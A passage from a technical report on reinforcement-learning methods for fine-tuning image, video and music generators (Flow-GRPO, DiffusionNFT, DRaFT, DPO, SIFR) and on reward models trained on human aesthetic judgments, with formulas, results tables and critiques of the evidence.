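and teaches the network to predict the *velocity* v = x₁ − x₀, which points from image to noise. To make a poster, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to t = 0. Nothing random happens on the way, so the starting noise completely determines the poster. The steps have no usable probabilities for the importance ratio, and the policy can't try out different choices.

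Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise at each step together with a correction. A step of length h becomes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets its strength. The added noise alone would spread the images out too much. The term with σ_t² counteracts this by moving x_t towards noisy images that are more probable at that point in the process. With very small steps, the two effects cancel exactly, so the random sampler produces the same distribution of images at every noise level as the original one. At 40 steps, Liu and colleagues found the two samplers' pictures visually indistinguishable.

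Each step is now a Gaussian draw, as in Black and colleagues' diffusion method, so the importance ratio is easy to compute. The KL penalty also simplifies to a multiple of the squared difference between the policy's velocity and the reference model's.

Too little noise made learning slow because the images in a group were too alike, and too much noise ruined the images, so all rewards were zero.

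The researchers generated training images in 10 steps and kept the usual 40 for finished ones. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only compares images within a group. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast with no loss in final reward, though it still used 24 data-centre GPUs and 24 images per prompt.

The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter generator, on three rewards. The first, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The second measures whether the picture shows the requested text. The third, PickScore, is a model trained on human choices between images. The last two columns give a separate picture-quality score from DeQA, a model that rates visual distortion. The original generator scored 4.07 on DeQA.

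| Reward | Before training | After, with KL penalty | After, without | Quality with penalty | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The penalty preserved quality with almost no loss of reward, although training took longer. When PickScore was the reward, training without the penalty hardly changed the quality score, but the model produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise.

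The policy also improved on prompts unlike those it was trained on. After it was trained to draw two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%. The most impressive results are in counting, placement and spelling, which a program can check. The evidence for better aesthetics is weaker because it comes from PickScore and other learned scorers, which, according to the paper, probably overlap with PickScore.

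*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month and also adapted GRPO by adding randomness to the sampler. It contributed a single framework that handled both diffusion and flow models and generated images, and also videos from either text or a still image. According to *Learning What to Trust* (2025), the method also selected which time steps to train on and how to set the starting noise. *DanceGRPO* reports improvements over its baselines of up to 181%, the largest of many results. Percentage improvements are hard to interpret for scores such as HPS-v2.1 that have no natural zero.

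### Training on noised copies of finished images

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) avoids step probabilities. It takes a finished image, adds noise and has the network predict the velocity, as in ordinary training. The reward determines whether training moves the network towards or away from that prediction. Any sampler can produce the images, and the developer only has to store the finished ones.

The method first rescales each image's advantage to a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) describes r as splitting the old policy's images into a positive distribution, proportional to rπ_old, and a negative one, proportional to (1 − r)π_old. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best images uses only the positive distribution and discards the information in the bad images.

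Training two separate networks for good and bad images would be wasteful, so DiffusionNFT builds both predictions from the current network's velocity v_θ and the old network's v_old:

$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}).$$

(Here β is a step-size setting, not the strength of the KL penalty.) With v as the correct velocity for the noised image, the loss is

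$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2.$$

Writing d = v_θ − v_old for the change in the network's prediction and e = v − v_old for the old network's error, the loss expands to

$$\beta^2 \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\beta(2r-1)\, d\cdot e + \lVert e\rVert^2,$$

which is smallest at d = (2r − 1)e/β. For an image with r = 1, the network moves towards the velocity that would recreate it. For r = 0, it moves the same distance in the opposite direction, and for an average image it stays where it is. The first term keeps any of these moves from growing without limit.

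*DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. That figure is again the most favourable case, but a large gain is plausible because the method does not have to calculate probabilities along the whole sampling path. It still needs fresh images and a scorer, inherits the scorer's mistakes, and amplifies small differences as GRPO does.

### Following the scorer's gradient

Policy gradients get one number per poster. A differentiable scorer can supply far more, because it has a derivative for every pixel value. For a 1,024-by-1,024 colour image, that is about 3 million numbers. The image x₀ is itself a differentiable function of the generator's parameters, so the chain rule connects the two:

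$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0).$$

This method needs prompts and a differentiable reward model, but no advantages or probabilities. Two early examples from 2023 are ReFL, introduced with the ImageReward reward model, and DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. The DRaFT paper treats both as cases of one general algorithm that differ in where they cut off the gradient.

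Basic DRaFT sends the gradient back through every sampling step, so it has to keep or recompute the intermediate results from all of them. A variant, DRaFT-K, sends it back through only the last K steps. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) describes K as a trade-off between efficiency and performance, and notes that using just one step makes much better use of each sample. Because the early steps determine an image's overall structure, training through the last step alone probably affects surface finish more than composition.

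The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT, which uses the reward's gradient directly, reached higher aesthetic and prompt-matching scores sooner than reinforcement learning did. For scorers without derivatives, the survey describes training a differentiable network to imitate the scorer and using that network's gradient.

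Direct backpropagation is fast but risky, because a reward model's gradient points towards a higher score whether or not the change makes a better picture. Researchers use the same kind of gradient to construct *adversarial examples*, images with small alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The DRaFT paper creates some deliberately by training a generator on prompts such as "bear" and "mouse" to make pictures that a classifier labels "cat". A policy-gradient method can reinforce such a flaw only after a rollout happens to contain it, whereas direct backpropagation follows the gradient towards it. Direct backpropagation is therefore a good choice for short training with a trustworthy scorer, but dangerous for long training with a weak one.

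### Learning directly from stored pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither rollouts nor a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π* = π_ref e^{r/β}/Z, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which the formula recovers from the policy's probabilities. Z is still impossible to compute, but preference data only involve differences in reward. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual model of pairwise choices, gives the probability that people prefer a winner w to a loser l as

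$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Both posters answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. Fitting the human choices then becomes a matter of minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right).$$

This is the loss that would train a reward model, with the policy itself in the reward model's place.

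Suppose an annotator preferred a linocut to a flat illustration. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of this choice is 50%. If training doubles the linocut's probability and halves the illustration's, the prediction rises to 80% at β = 1, but only to 53% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model to fit the same choice. With one verdict per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two logarithms widens but never reaches zero, so training always favors a wider gap.

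For diffusion models, the obstacle is once more the probability of a finished image. Diffusion-DPO replaces the exact loss with an upper bound that involves single denoising steps, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. In practice, training adds noise to both stored images and measures how well the policy and the reference model predict that noise. With ℓ for the squared prediction error, *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a loss of the form

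$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta T \omega\,\Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \big[\ell_\theta(w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(w)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(l)\big],$$

where T is the number of steps and ω a weight that depends on the noise level. The loss falls when the policy gets better at denoising winners relative to losers. Only the difference counts, so the policy can also reduce the loss by getting worse at both, provided it gets worse at losers faster.

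DPO takes little compute because it trains on stored pairs, needs two networks, and generates no images during training. But the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. They show the strengths and mistakes of the generators that made them, and the policy's own soon differ. If the policy starts adding a sixth finger to hands, no stored pair may penalize that. Training also never tests whether people like something new that the policy produces. An existing reward model can score a poster unlike any in its training data, though perhaps wrongly, but DPO doesn't use that score.

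Liu and colleagues measured part of this loss. They trained DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group. One version took all its images from the original model, and the other switched to the latest policy every 40 steps. The version with newer images did better, and Flow-GRPO outperformed both versions on PickScore and GenEval. The comparison comes from Flow-GRPO's developers, though they did tune β for the stronger DPO version. DPO also used only two images from each group of 24, and the version with newer images needed the separate scorer that DPO was meant to remove.

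### What recent systems use

Most recent work on image generators trains on fresh rollouts and uses group-relative advantages. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" in research around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. This research has spread from images to video, speech and 3D objects. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system trained using GRPO with several reward models. However, the field has not settled on one update rule. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that image and video models still lack a standard method like those for language models.

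SIFR, from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin, belongs with DiffusionNFT. Its starting point is a simple loss: multiply the ordinary flow-matching error for each generated image by that image's advantage,

$$A\,\lVert v_\theta - v\rVert^2.$$

Training moves the network's prediction towards good images and away from bad ones. When A is negative, the loss falls without limit as the error grows, so the network can keep lowering it by making its predictions worse. Liao and colleagues show that DiffusionNFT and several related methods make the same updates as this loss plus a pull towards an earlier version of the network. In DiffusionNFT, this pull produces the β²‖d‖² term.

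SIFR explicitly pulls the network toward a reference network. The developer sets a limit on how far, on average, the network's velocities may move from those of the reference. After each round, the algorithm strengthens the pull if the network has exceeded the limit and weakens it if the network has moved less. When the researchers set negative advantages to zero, so that the network trained only on the good images, training collapsed even with the pull in place.

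The experiments covered generators with 2.5, 9 and 64 billion parameters. On the largest, DiffusionNFT and another recent method, RAM, levelled off at a PickScore of about 24.4. SIFR passed that score in roughly a quarter of the rounds and kept improving. After training on three rewards at once, SIFR also scored highest on all three generators under HPSv3 and ImageReward, which it had not trained on. Under UnifiedReward 2.0, RAM scored slightly higher than SIFR on the two smaller generators.

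These results show that SIFR raises automated scores quickly and without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that the pictures improve, because the scorers all learned to predict human preferences and may share the same biases. SIFR's default reference is a moving average of recent versions of the network, so the budget limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it ends up from the original model. Developers can limit that distance by adding a fixed reference with its own budget, and they would have good reason to do so over 2,000 rounds of training against an imperfect scorer.

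## Reward models trained on human aesthetic judgments

So far, this report has treated PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 as finished models that assign a score to an image. The meaning of that score depends on what the people who judged the training images had to record and how the training loss uses those records.

### Ratings, choices and separate qualities

The simplest thing to ask for is a rating. An annotator looks at one festival poster and gives it a score y, perhaps from 1 to 5. The reward model R sees the poster x and the request c, and learns to reduce the squared error

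$$\big(R(x, c) - y\big)^2.$$

If the model predicts 3.5 and the annotator gave a 4, the loss is 0.25. Ratings put posters for different requests on a common scale, but annotators use the scale differently, so one annotator's 4 may mean the same as another's 3.

A choice between two posters avoids that problem, because the annotator only has to decide which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, turns the choice into a loss. Suppose the reward model gives two posters scores of 2.0 and 1.2. The predicted probability that the first wins is

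$$\sigma(2.0 - 1.2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69.$$

The loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the annotator chooses the first poster and −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if they choose the second. The magnitude of the gradient on the difference in scores equals the probability that the model gave to the poster the annotator rejected, so the gradient is more than twice as large when the annotator makes the less likely choice (0.69 against 0.31).

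The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a model trained on pairs for the same request never learns whether festival posters in general deserve higher scores than wedding invitations. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but it can mislead a developer who applies one cut-off score to pictures for many different requests.

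Many datasets let annotators do more than pick one of two pictures. If they call a tie, the target probability is 0.5 for each picture, and the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Annotators can also rank k pictures, which gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking nine pictures gives 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person's view of one set. The number of comparisons can therefore exaggerate how much independent judgment a dataset contains.

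Developers can also ask raters to judge qualities such as colour, anatomy and fit to the request separately. They then train one output or one model per quality, with either loss, and combine the results. The separate judgments record why raters preferred an image, but the developer must decide how much weight to give each quality.

### Five image scorers

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which Black and colleagues used as a reward, was trained on ratings from sources that include 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site, most of them rated several times on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor relies on CLIP, a network that gives an image and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers. It computes a weighted sum of CLIP's numbers for the image and does not use the prompt. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers, but the non-linear functions between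 them are commented out, so they are equivalent to a single linear layer. According to LAION, other networks had slightly lower error on the ratings, but the developers chose the linear one because, in their subjective view, it ranked the most appealing pictures highest. Their taste therefore directly influenced a scorer that later helped to select training data for Stable Diffusion.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on comparisons between images. Annotators rated four to nine images per prompt on match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. Two months of work produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts. The network, built on a CLIP-like model called BLIP, overfitted so quickly that the developers froze some of its layers. Increasing the training data from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

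In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect preference data for PickScore instead of hiring annotators. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one. The version of the dataset used for PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on it took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

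PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (above 50% because a tie earns half a point). Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but the experts were friends and colleagues who did not know what each user had in mind when writing the prompt. The researchers also tuned PickScore's threshold for declaring a tie but made no such adjustment for the experts. With only 500 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so PickScore may not be more accurate than the experts.

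In earlier datasets, users and annotators had mostly compared images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used images from nine generators, as well as real photographs, in *Human Preference Score v2*. They also had ChatGPT rewrite user prompts without style words, because 15% of the prompts in their source named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The dataset has 798,090 choices, of which 645,090 come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person. In the test set, where ten people ranked every group, agreement ranged from 62% to 93% depending on which two generators were compared, and was lower when they were of similar quality.

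*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL. It also added images from newer generators, choices by users of the image generator Midjourney, and 57,759 good photographs to mark the upper end of quality. An older, automatic aesthetic predictor selected those photographs, so it helped define what HPSv3 rates as excellent. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair of images, except the Midjourney pairs.

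HPSv3 also predicts how uncertain each score is. It gives every image a mean score and a standard deviation, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two images' score distributions. In the earlier example, a standard deviation of 1 on each score would lower the predicted chance that the first poster is preferred from 0.69 to roughly 0.64. The model can therefore predict a probability closer to 0.5 for an uncertain pair without moving their mean scores closer together.

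Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own test set. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four later scorers on ImageReward's test comparisons. Xu, Liu and colleagues had already tested the LAION predictor on the same comparisons. The last column gives the closest available measure of human agreement for each scorer's own dataset.

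| Scorer | Human judgments | Network | Accuracy on ImageReward's test | Human agreement on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor (2022) | Ratings from three datasets | Linear model on CLIP | 57.4% | – |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 pairs | BLIP | 65.1% | 65.3% between annotators |
| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 choices | CLIP | 61.6% | 68.0% between experts and users |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | CLIP | 65.7% | 59.9% on average |
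| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million choices | Qwen2-VL | 66.8% | 76.5% on average |

HPSv3 was trained on more than eight times as many comparisons as ImageReward and uses a much stronger network, but it scored only 1.7 percentage points higher on this test. PickScore does worse on this test than on its own, and ImageReward scored only 61.1% on PickScore's test, so each scorer partly learned the habits of its own annotators.

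It is unclear how much the current scorers can still improve. Two of ImageReward's annotators agree on 65.3% of pairs, but a scorer could match an annotator more often than that by always predicting the majority's choice. If every pair were equally contentious, about 78% of annotators would side with the majority on each, so a perfect scorer would match a random annotator 78% of the time. At the other extreme, annotators might all agree on 31% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their overall agreement would still be 65.3%, but no scorer could exceed that figure except by luck. The current scorers may have reached the ceiling or still be more than ten points below it.

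HPSv3's high agreement figure should be read with similar care. Ma and colleagues present it as evidence of better annotation, and their annotators did have to pass a test against the verdicts of 20 professional artists. But the dataset also covers a wider range of quality, which makes many pairs easier. Of the pairs judged by annotators, HPSv3 was trained only on those with a confidence level above 95%, which removes noise but also most of the close calls. Images in a GRPO group come from one policy and one prompt, so the scorer mostly has to judge close calls when it scores them. The scarcity of close calls in HPSv3's training data may partly explain why it did so badly on Lai and colleagues' set of uniformly good posters.

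As of 2026, the first four scorers are mainly of historical interest as models of taste, but they are still used as tools. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic* offers the LAION predictor for filtering image collections, and Liao and colleagues still trained and compared generators on PickScore. HPSv3 serves as a general-purpose filter and benchmark. Large developers now tend to build their own reward signals by fine-tuning vision-language models on private judgments, with a separate scorer for each quality.

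### Layered rewards in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

The June 2026 report by Xu and colleagues on the image generator Qwen-Image-2.0-RL describes such a system in unusual detail. The system uses three reward models for text-to-image generation, all fine-tuned from Qwen vision-language models that reason in words before giving a score.

The first scores only how well the picture matches the prompt. It checks, in order, whether the picture has the right objects in the right numbers, with the right colours, sizes and materials, in the right places, and doing the right things. A picture that fails the early checks gets a low score however well it does on the later ones. The second scores aesthetics: composition, lighting, texture and overall coherence. The third applies to people, and covers facial attractiveness, the realism of skin and hair, and errors such as the wrong number of fingers.

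The developers call this a layered design, because a beautiful picture of the wrong thing is a failure. In training, however, the three rewards are simply added after normalization within each group:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_k(x_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k in the group. Normalizing each reward before summing stops one with a wide numerical range from dominating the sum. But a high score on one reward can still make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.5 on each of two rewards, a poster that is one standard deviation below average in matching the prompt and 1.4 above average in looks has an advantage of +0.2, so training makes the model more likely to generate it. The weights w_k depend on the type of prompt, with more weight on the portrait reward for pictures of people and on prompt matching for pictures with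 lettering.

The developers trained aesthetic reward models on both ratings and choices. For ratings, annotators gave each image 1 to 5 points for quality (clarity, lighting, colour, style and texture) and for fidelity (correct structure and no typical AI artifacts). The reward model also answers with a number from 1 to 5, and the final score is the average of these numbers weighted by the model's probabilities:

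$$R(x, c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s \mid x, c).$$

If the model assigns a probability of 10% to a rating of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the score is 4.2. This allows finer distinctions than the annotators' five-point scale.

To collect choices, annotators compared two images for the same prompt under a strict order of priorities: matching the text, freedom from structural distortion, texture, and lastly aesthetic appeal. The resulting model also gives each image a single score, but was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

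The team trained the generator with each reward model and preferred the images from the one trained on ratings, which had finer texture and fewer artifacts. They attribute this to ratings recording how good an image is, whereas a choice between two images records only which is better. They then used ratings to train all their vision-language reward models.

The only evidence for this is sample images for three prompts, with no count of how often people preferred either result. The two datasets also differed in their prompts and instructions, although the developers describe them as differing only in annotation format. Annotators who chose between images had to put text matching first and beauty last, while those who gave ratings did not judge text matching. A reward model trained on the choices could therefore lead to plainer pictures even if the format made no difference.

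The explanation is also less obvious than it sounds, because GRPO discards the absolute level of a score and rescales the differences. *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly supports it. In its tests on photographs, a scorer trained only to rank images separated good ones from bad ones but gave inaccurate scores, while one trained only on absolute scores also failed to reproduce the spread of human ratings. The paper's own scorer combines both objectives. These findings are consistent with the success of pairwise rewards in *Pref-GRPO*, where the reward model compared two images during the generator's training, because the Qwen comparison concerns only how the reward model itself was trained.

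Calibrated scores are more clearly useful for choosing prompts. Before training, the base generator makes a group of images for each candidate prompt, and the developers keep the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward exceeds a threshold. In the earlier GRPO example, this filter could keep the group with rewards from 5 to 7 and drop the one with rewards from 6.00 to 6.02. The filter runs only once, on the base generator's images, so near-ties can reappear during training as the generator becomes more consistent.

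The best evidence for the whole system comes from public arenas, where users vote between two images without knowing which models made them. The generator's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for text-to-image generation, a gain of 78 points. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so the gain converts into an expected win rate against the original generator:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-78/400}} \approx 0.61.$$

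Users would thus prefer the trained generator's picture about 61% of the time. For image editing, where the rewards cover following instructions and preserving a person's face, the rating rose by 93 points to 1349, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 63%. These gains are clear but moderate, and they reflect the complete pipeline. The developers trained separate policies for generation and editing and then taught a single model to imitate both, so the arena results don't show how much any one reward contributed.

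On Qwen-Image-Bench, an automated benchmark that scores five categories, the overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8. The largest gains were in creative generation (6.7 points) and real-world fidelity (4.3 points). The aesthetics score rose by 1.6 points, the smallest gain of the five.

### Video

Most video scorers before 2026 gave one general score for visual quality. For *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked aesthetic experts, most of them from art academies, to judge videos separately on three dimensions, which together contain 15 criteria. *Visual aesthetics* covers colour and light. *Visual fidelity* covers sharpness, stable shapes and believable physics. *Visual plausibility*, despite its name, covers camera work, such as composition and focal length.

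Four generators each made one video per prompt for about 20,000 prompts, and the experts picked the best and worst of the four. About 19,000 of the resulting pairs were used for training and 2,500 for a test set, AesVideo-Bench.

The researchers built the reward model on InternVL 3.5, a general vision-language model that initially identified the type of shot composition correctly only about 20% of the time. They therefore first trained it on labelled images to recognize 16 basic concepts, such as exposure and light source. They then taught it the format for comparing two videos. Finally, they trained the reward model itself with GRPO, treating the experts' recorded verdicts as the correct answers and giving the model one point for each of the three dimensions on which it matched them.

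One version of AesRM gives only verdicts, and a second also explains them criterion by criterion. To train the second version, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' verdicts and brief reasons and had it expand them into detailed explanations. Gemini's explanations sometimes cited defects that weren't there, such as severe colour artifacts in a normal video. The researchers reduced these errors by sampling several explanations and keeping the parts that agreed. Adding explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% to 69.4%.

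The best competing scorer on AesVideo-Bench, the LAION predictor, reached 56.2%, but it is made for still images, so the competition was weak. AesRM also had the advantage of training on verdicts from the same experts who judged the benchmark. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which records general preferences, the two versions of AesRM scored 51.6% and 59.7% with ties excluded, while a scorer from that benchmark's developers scored 75.3%. The two groups of annotators evidently meant different things by "better video".

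A reward model that compares two videos can be influenced by their order, which cannot happen when it scores each video on its own. When Han and colleagues swapped the order of the two videos, AesRM reversed its preference for 16% of pairs without explanations and 21% with them. A general-purpose reward model did so for 30%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.2, giving more weight to training videos that AesRM scored highly. Experts saw a noticeable improvement in about 45% of the videos and attributed three quarters of those improvements to aesthetics. Both the fine-tuning and the expert study used AesVideo-Bench, so the gain on unfamiliar requests could be smaller.

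### Music

*MusicRL* (2024) used Google's music generator MusicLM to compare automatic rewards with rewards learned from listeners. The researchers trained one version of MusicLM on two automatic rewards, one for matching the text and one for sound quality. Excluding ties, people preferred its music to the original model's 83% of the time. The researchers trained a second version with a reward model fitted to MusicLM users' choices between pairs of clips. People preferred this version to the original 74% of the time.

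The automatic rewards thus did better alone, but listeners' choices contained information that those rewards missed. When the researchers trained the first version further with the listeners' reward model added, the result beat every alternative more than 62% of the time. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), text match and audio quality account for only part of what listeners prefer. The dataset is private, so other groups could not build on it.

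*Musicality*, or how good the clip is as music, seems to account for most of the rest. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) used predicted scores for musicality and for match to the instructions to explain users' votes on Music Arena, a site where people compare generated clips. Musicality had by far the greater influence. However, both scores came from models, and instruction matching could also look unimportant if it was measured poorly.

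Open alternatives have begun to appear, including *TuneJury* (2026), a reward model trained on human pairwise comparisons with the same logistic loss as the image scorers. It needs only a prompt and an audio clip, whereas some music reward models also take lyrics or a reference recording. Using the frozen scorer raised its reward in three applications, but the effect on other measures depended on the generator. TangoFlux started with low rewards, and its output moved closer to a set of real music and matched the text better. A small version of Stable Audio Open started with higher rewards and got worse on both measures as its reward rose. Two generators are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with a scorer that identifies bad music reliably but is much less reliable at distinguishing decent music from better music.

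### What current scorers still miss

When a person prefers one picture to another, the choice alone does not show whether they liked its colours, an extra dog in it or both. Reward models can often predict such choices from style alone. They also miss many visible defects, which generators can exploit. Su and colleagues tested whether reward models recognise what a picture contains by keeping the picture fixed and changing the caption. The model had to score a correct caption higher than one with, for example, the wrong number of objects or left and right swapped.

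CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 49% and 54% on two tests of object position, where guessing gives 50%. They scored between 53% and 58% on a counting test. HPSv3 did much better on the position tests (79% and 86%) but scored only 63% on the counting test. It was also worse than ImageReward at detecting when a caption mentioned something extra (80% against 96%).

HPSv3 averaged 76.5% across the visual tests, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no training on preferences, averaged 89.4%. HPSv3 was still about ten percentage points better at predicting human choices. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but HPSv3's paper names the earlier Qwen2-VL, so the comparison may not show exactly what training removed. However, Su and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in a controlled experiment when they trained a smaller model on ImageReward's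 data.

The usual protections against forgetting did not help much. Training only a few layers or a small set of added parameters preserved a little more visual understanding but made the model less accurate at predicting preferences. Averaging the trained and original networks gave no improvement. Training the model's probability of answering "yes" to "Is this a good image of …?" preserved most of its understanding but lowered its accuracy at predicting preferences by two percentage points.

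Their solution changes the data. Any score can be split into a part a(x) that depends only on the picture and a part m(x, c) for how well it matches the prompt. An ordinary comparison between two pictures for one prompt trains the difference

$$a(x_w) - a(x_l) + m(x_w, c) - m(x_l, c),$$

and the model can make this large through a alone. With one picture and two captions, a(x) cancels and only

$$m(x, c_w) - m(x, c_l)$$

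remains. The researchers made such pairs, which they call CrossPairs, from existing datasets of questions about images, so they needed no new annotation. CrossPairs made up about a quarter of the training data, and ImageReward's comparisons the rest.

The resulting two-billion-parameter scorer was much better at image understanding than the other preference-trained models, and it predicted human choices with 66.3% accuracy, about the same as HPSv3. Two generators trained on it with DiffusionNFT scored an average of 5.5% higher on GenEval, which checks a picture's content, than generators trained on other reward models. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait against black.

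Qwen-Image-2.0-RL addresses the same confusion with a separate reward model for prompt matching. Both approaches improve the scoring of prompt matching, which has a correct answer. CrossPairs don't indicate which of two equally faithful posters looks better, and the new scorer predicts human choices no more accurately than its predecessors.

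## Building a reward from few labels

ImageReward and HPSv3 each learned from more than 100,000 human comparisons. An artist or a small studio can supply perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand judgments. At ten seconds a picture, one person could rate about 1,700 pictures in under five hours. Those are too few judgments to train a network from scratch, so small projects start with a model that can already recognise pictures or explain jokes, and use their own judgments to adapt it or to choose what it compares.

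### Watercolours painted in code

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how Narreddi, a designer, and two collaborators trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen language model to paint flowers by writing JavaScript, after a first attempt failed. They chose code because a person can edit it directly, whereas changing a generated picture usually means prompting again. Given a request such as a peach hibiscus in watercolour, the model writes a program using p5.brush, a library of simulated brushes. A browser runs the program and saves the picture, a scoring procedure computes the reward, and GRPO updates the model.

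The first reward added up nine signals. The second kept some of them and replaced the rest with comparisons against reference paintings:

| Signal | Weight in first reward | Weight in second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 0.05 | 0.05, together with brush use |
| Code uses the brush library | 0.05 | – |
| Code length | 0.32, on a sliding scale | 0.05, pass or fail |
| HPSv3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.08 | – |
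| Recognisability | 0.10 | – |
| Aesthetics | 0.15 | – |
| Technique | 0.08 | – |
| Depth | 0.07 | – |
| Wins against reference paintings | – | 0.60 |

Training with the first reward stalled at about 0.65, and every rollout was the same flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals. A program would have scored 0.42 just for running, using the brushes and having the right length, so the six signals about the picture itself would have contributed only about 0.23 of a possible 0.58.

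Narreddi found the cause by looking at each signal separately. The length term had saturated by step 30. Under GRPO, a term that is equal for every rollout has no effect, so nearly a third of the reward had become useless.

Language-model judges supplied five of the signals, with a combined weight of 0.48, and their scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.95. If n signals each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

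$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

For five signals with a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.92σ², compared with 0.2σ² for five independent signals. The five judges therefore provided little more information than one, so asking separately about technique and depth gave the model almost no separate reason to improve either. The scores could still have been accurate, since five accurate measures of a single quality would also agree. Only HPSv3 still varied substantially, and it had a weight of just 0.10.

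For the second attempt, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope". The 117 images rated "love" formed the core of a pool of 581 reference paintings. In each rollout, a judge model compared the new image with two paintings drawn at random from the pool, each time picking the better hibiscus watercolour. The share of comparisons the new image won was the main part of its reward.

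Training with this reward reached 0.65 three times faster and kept rising. The programs also shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. Narreddi attributes this to the model learning that a winning composition does not need verbose code.

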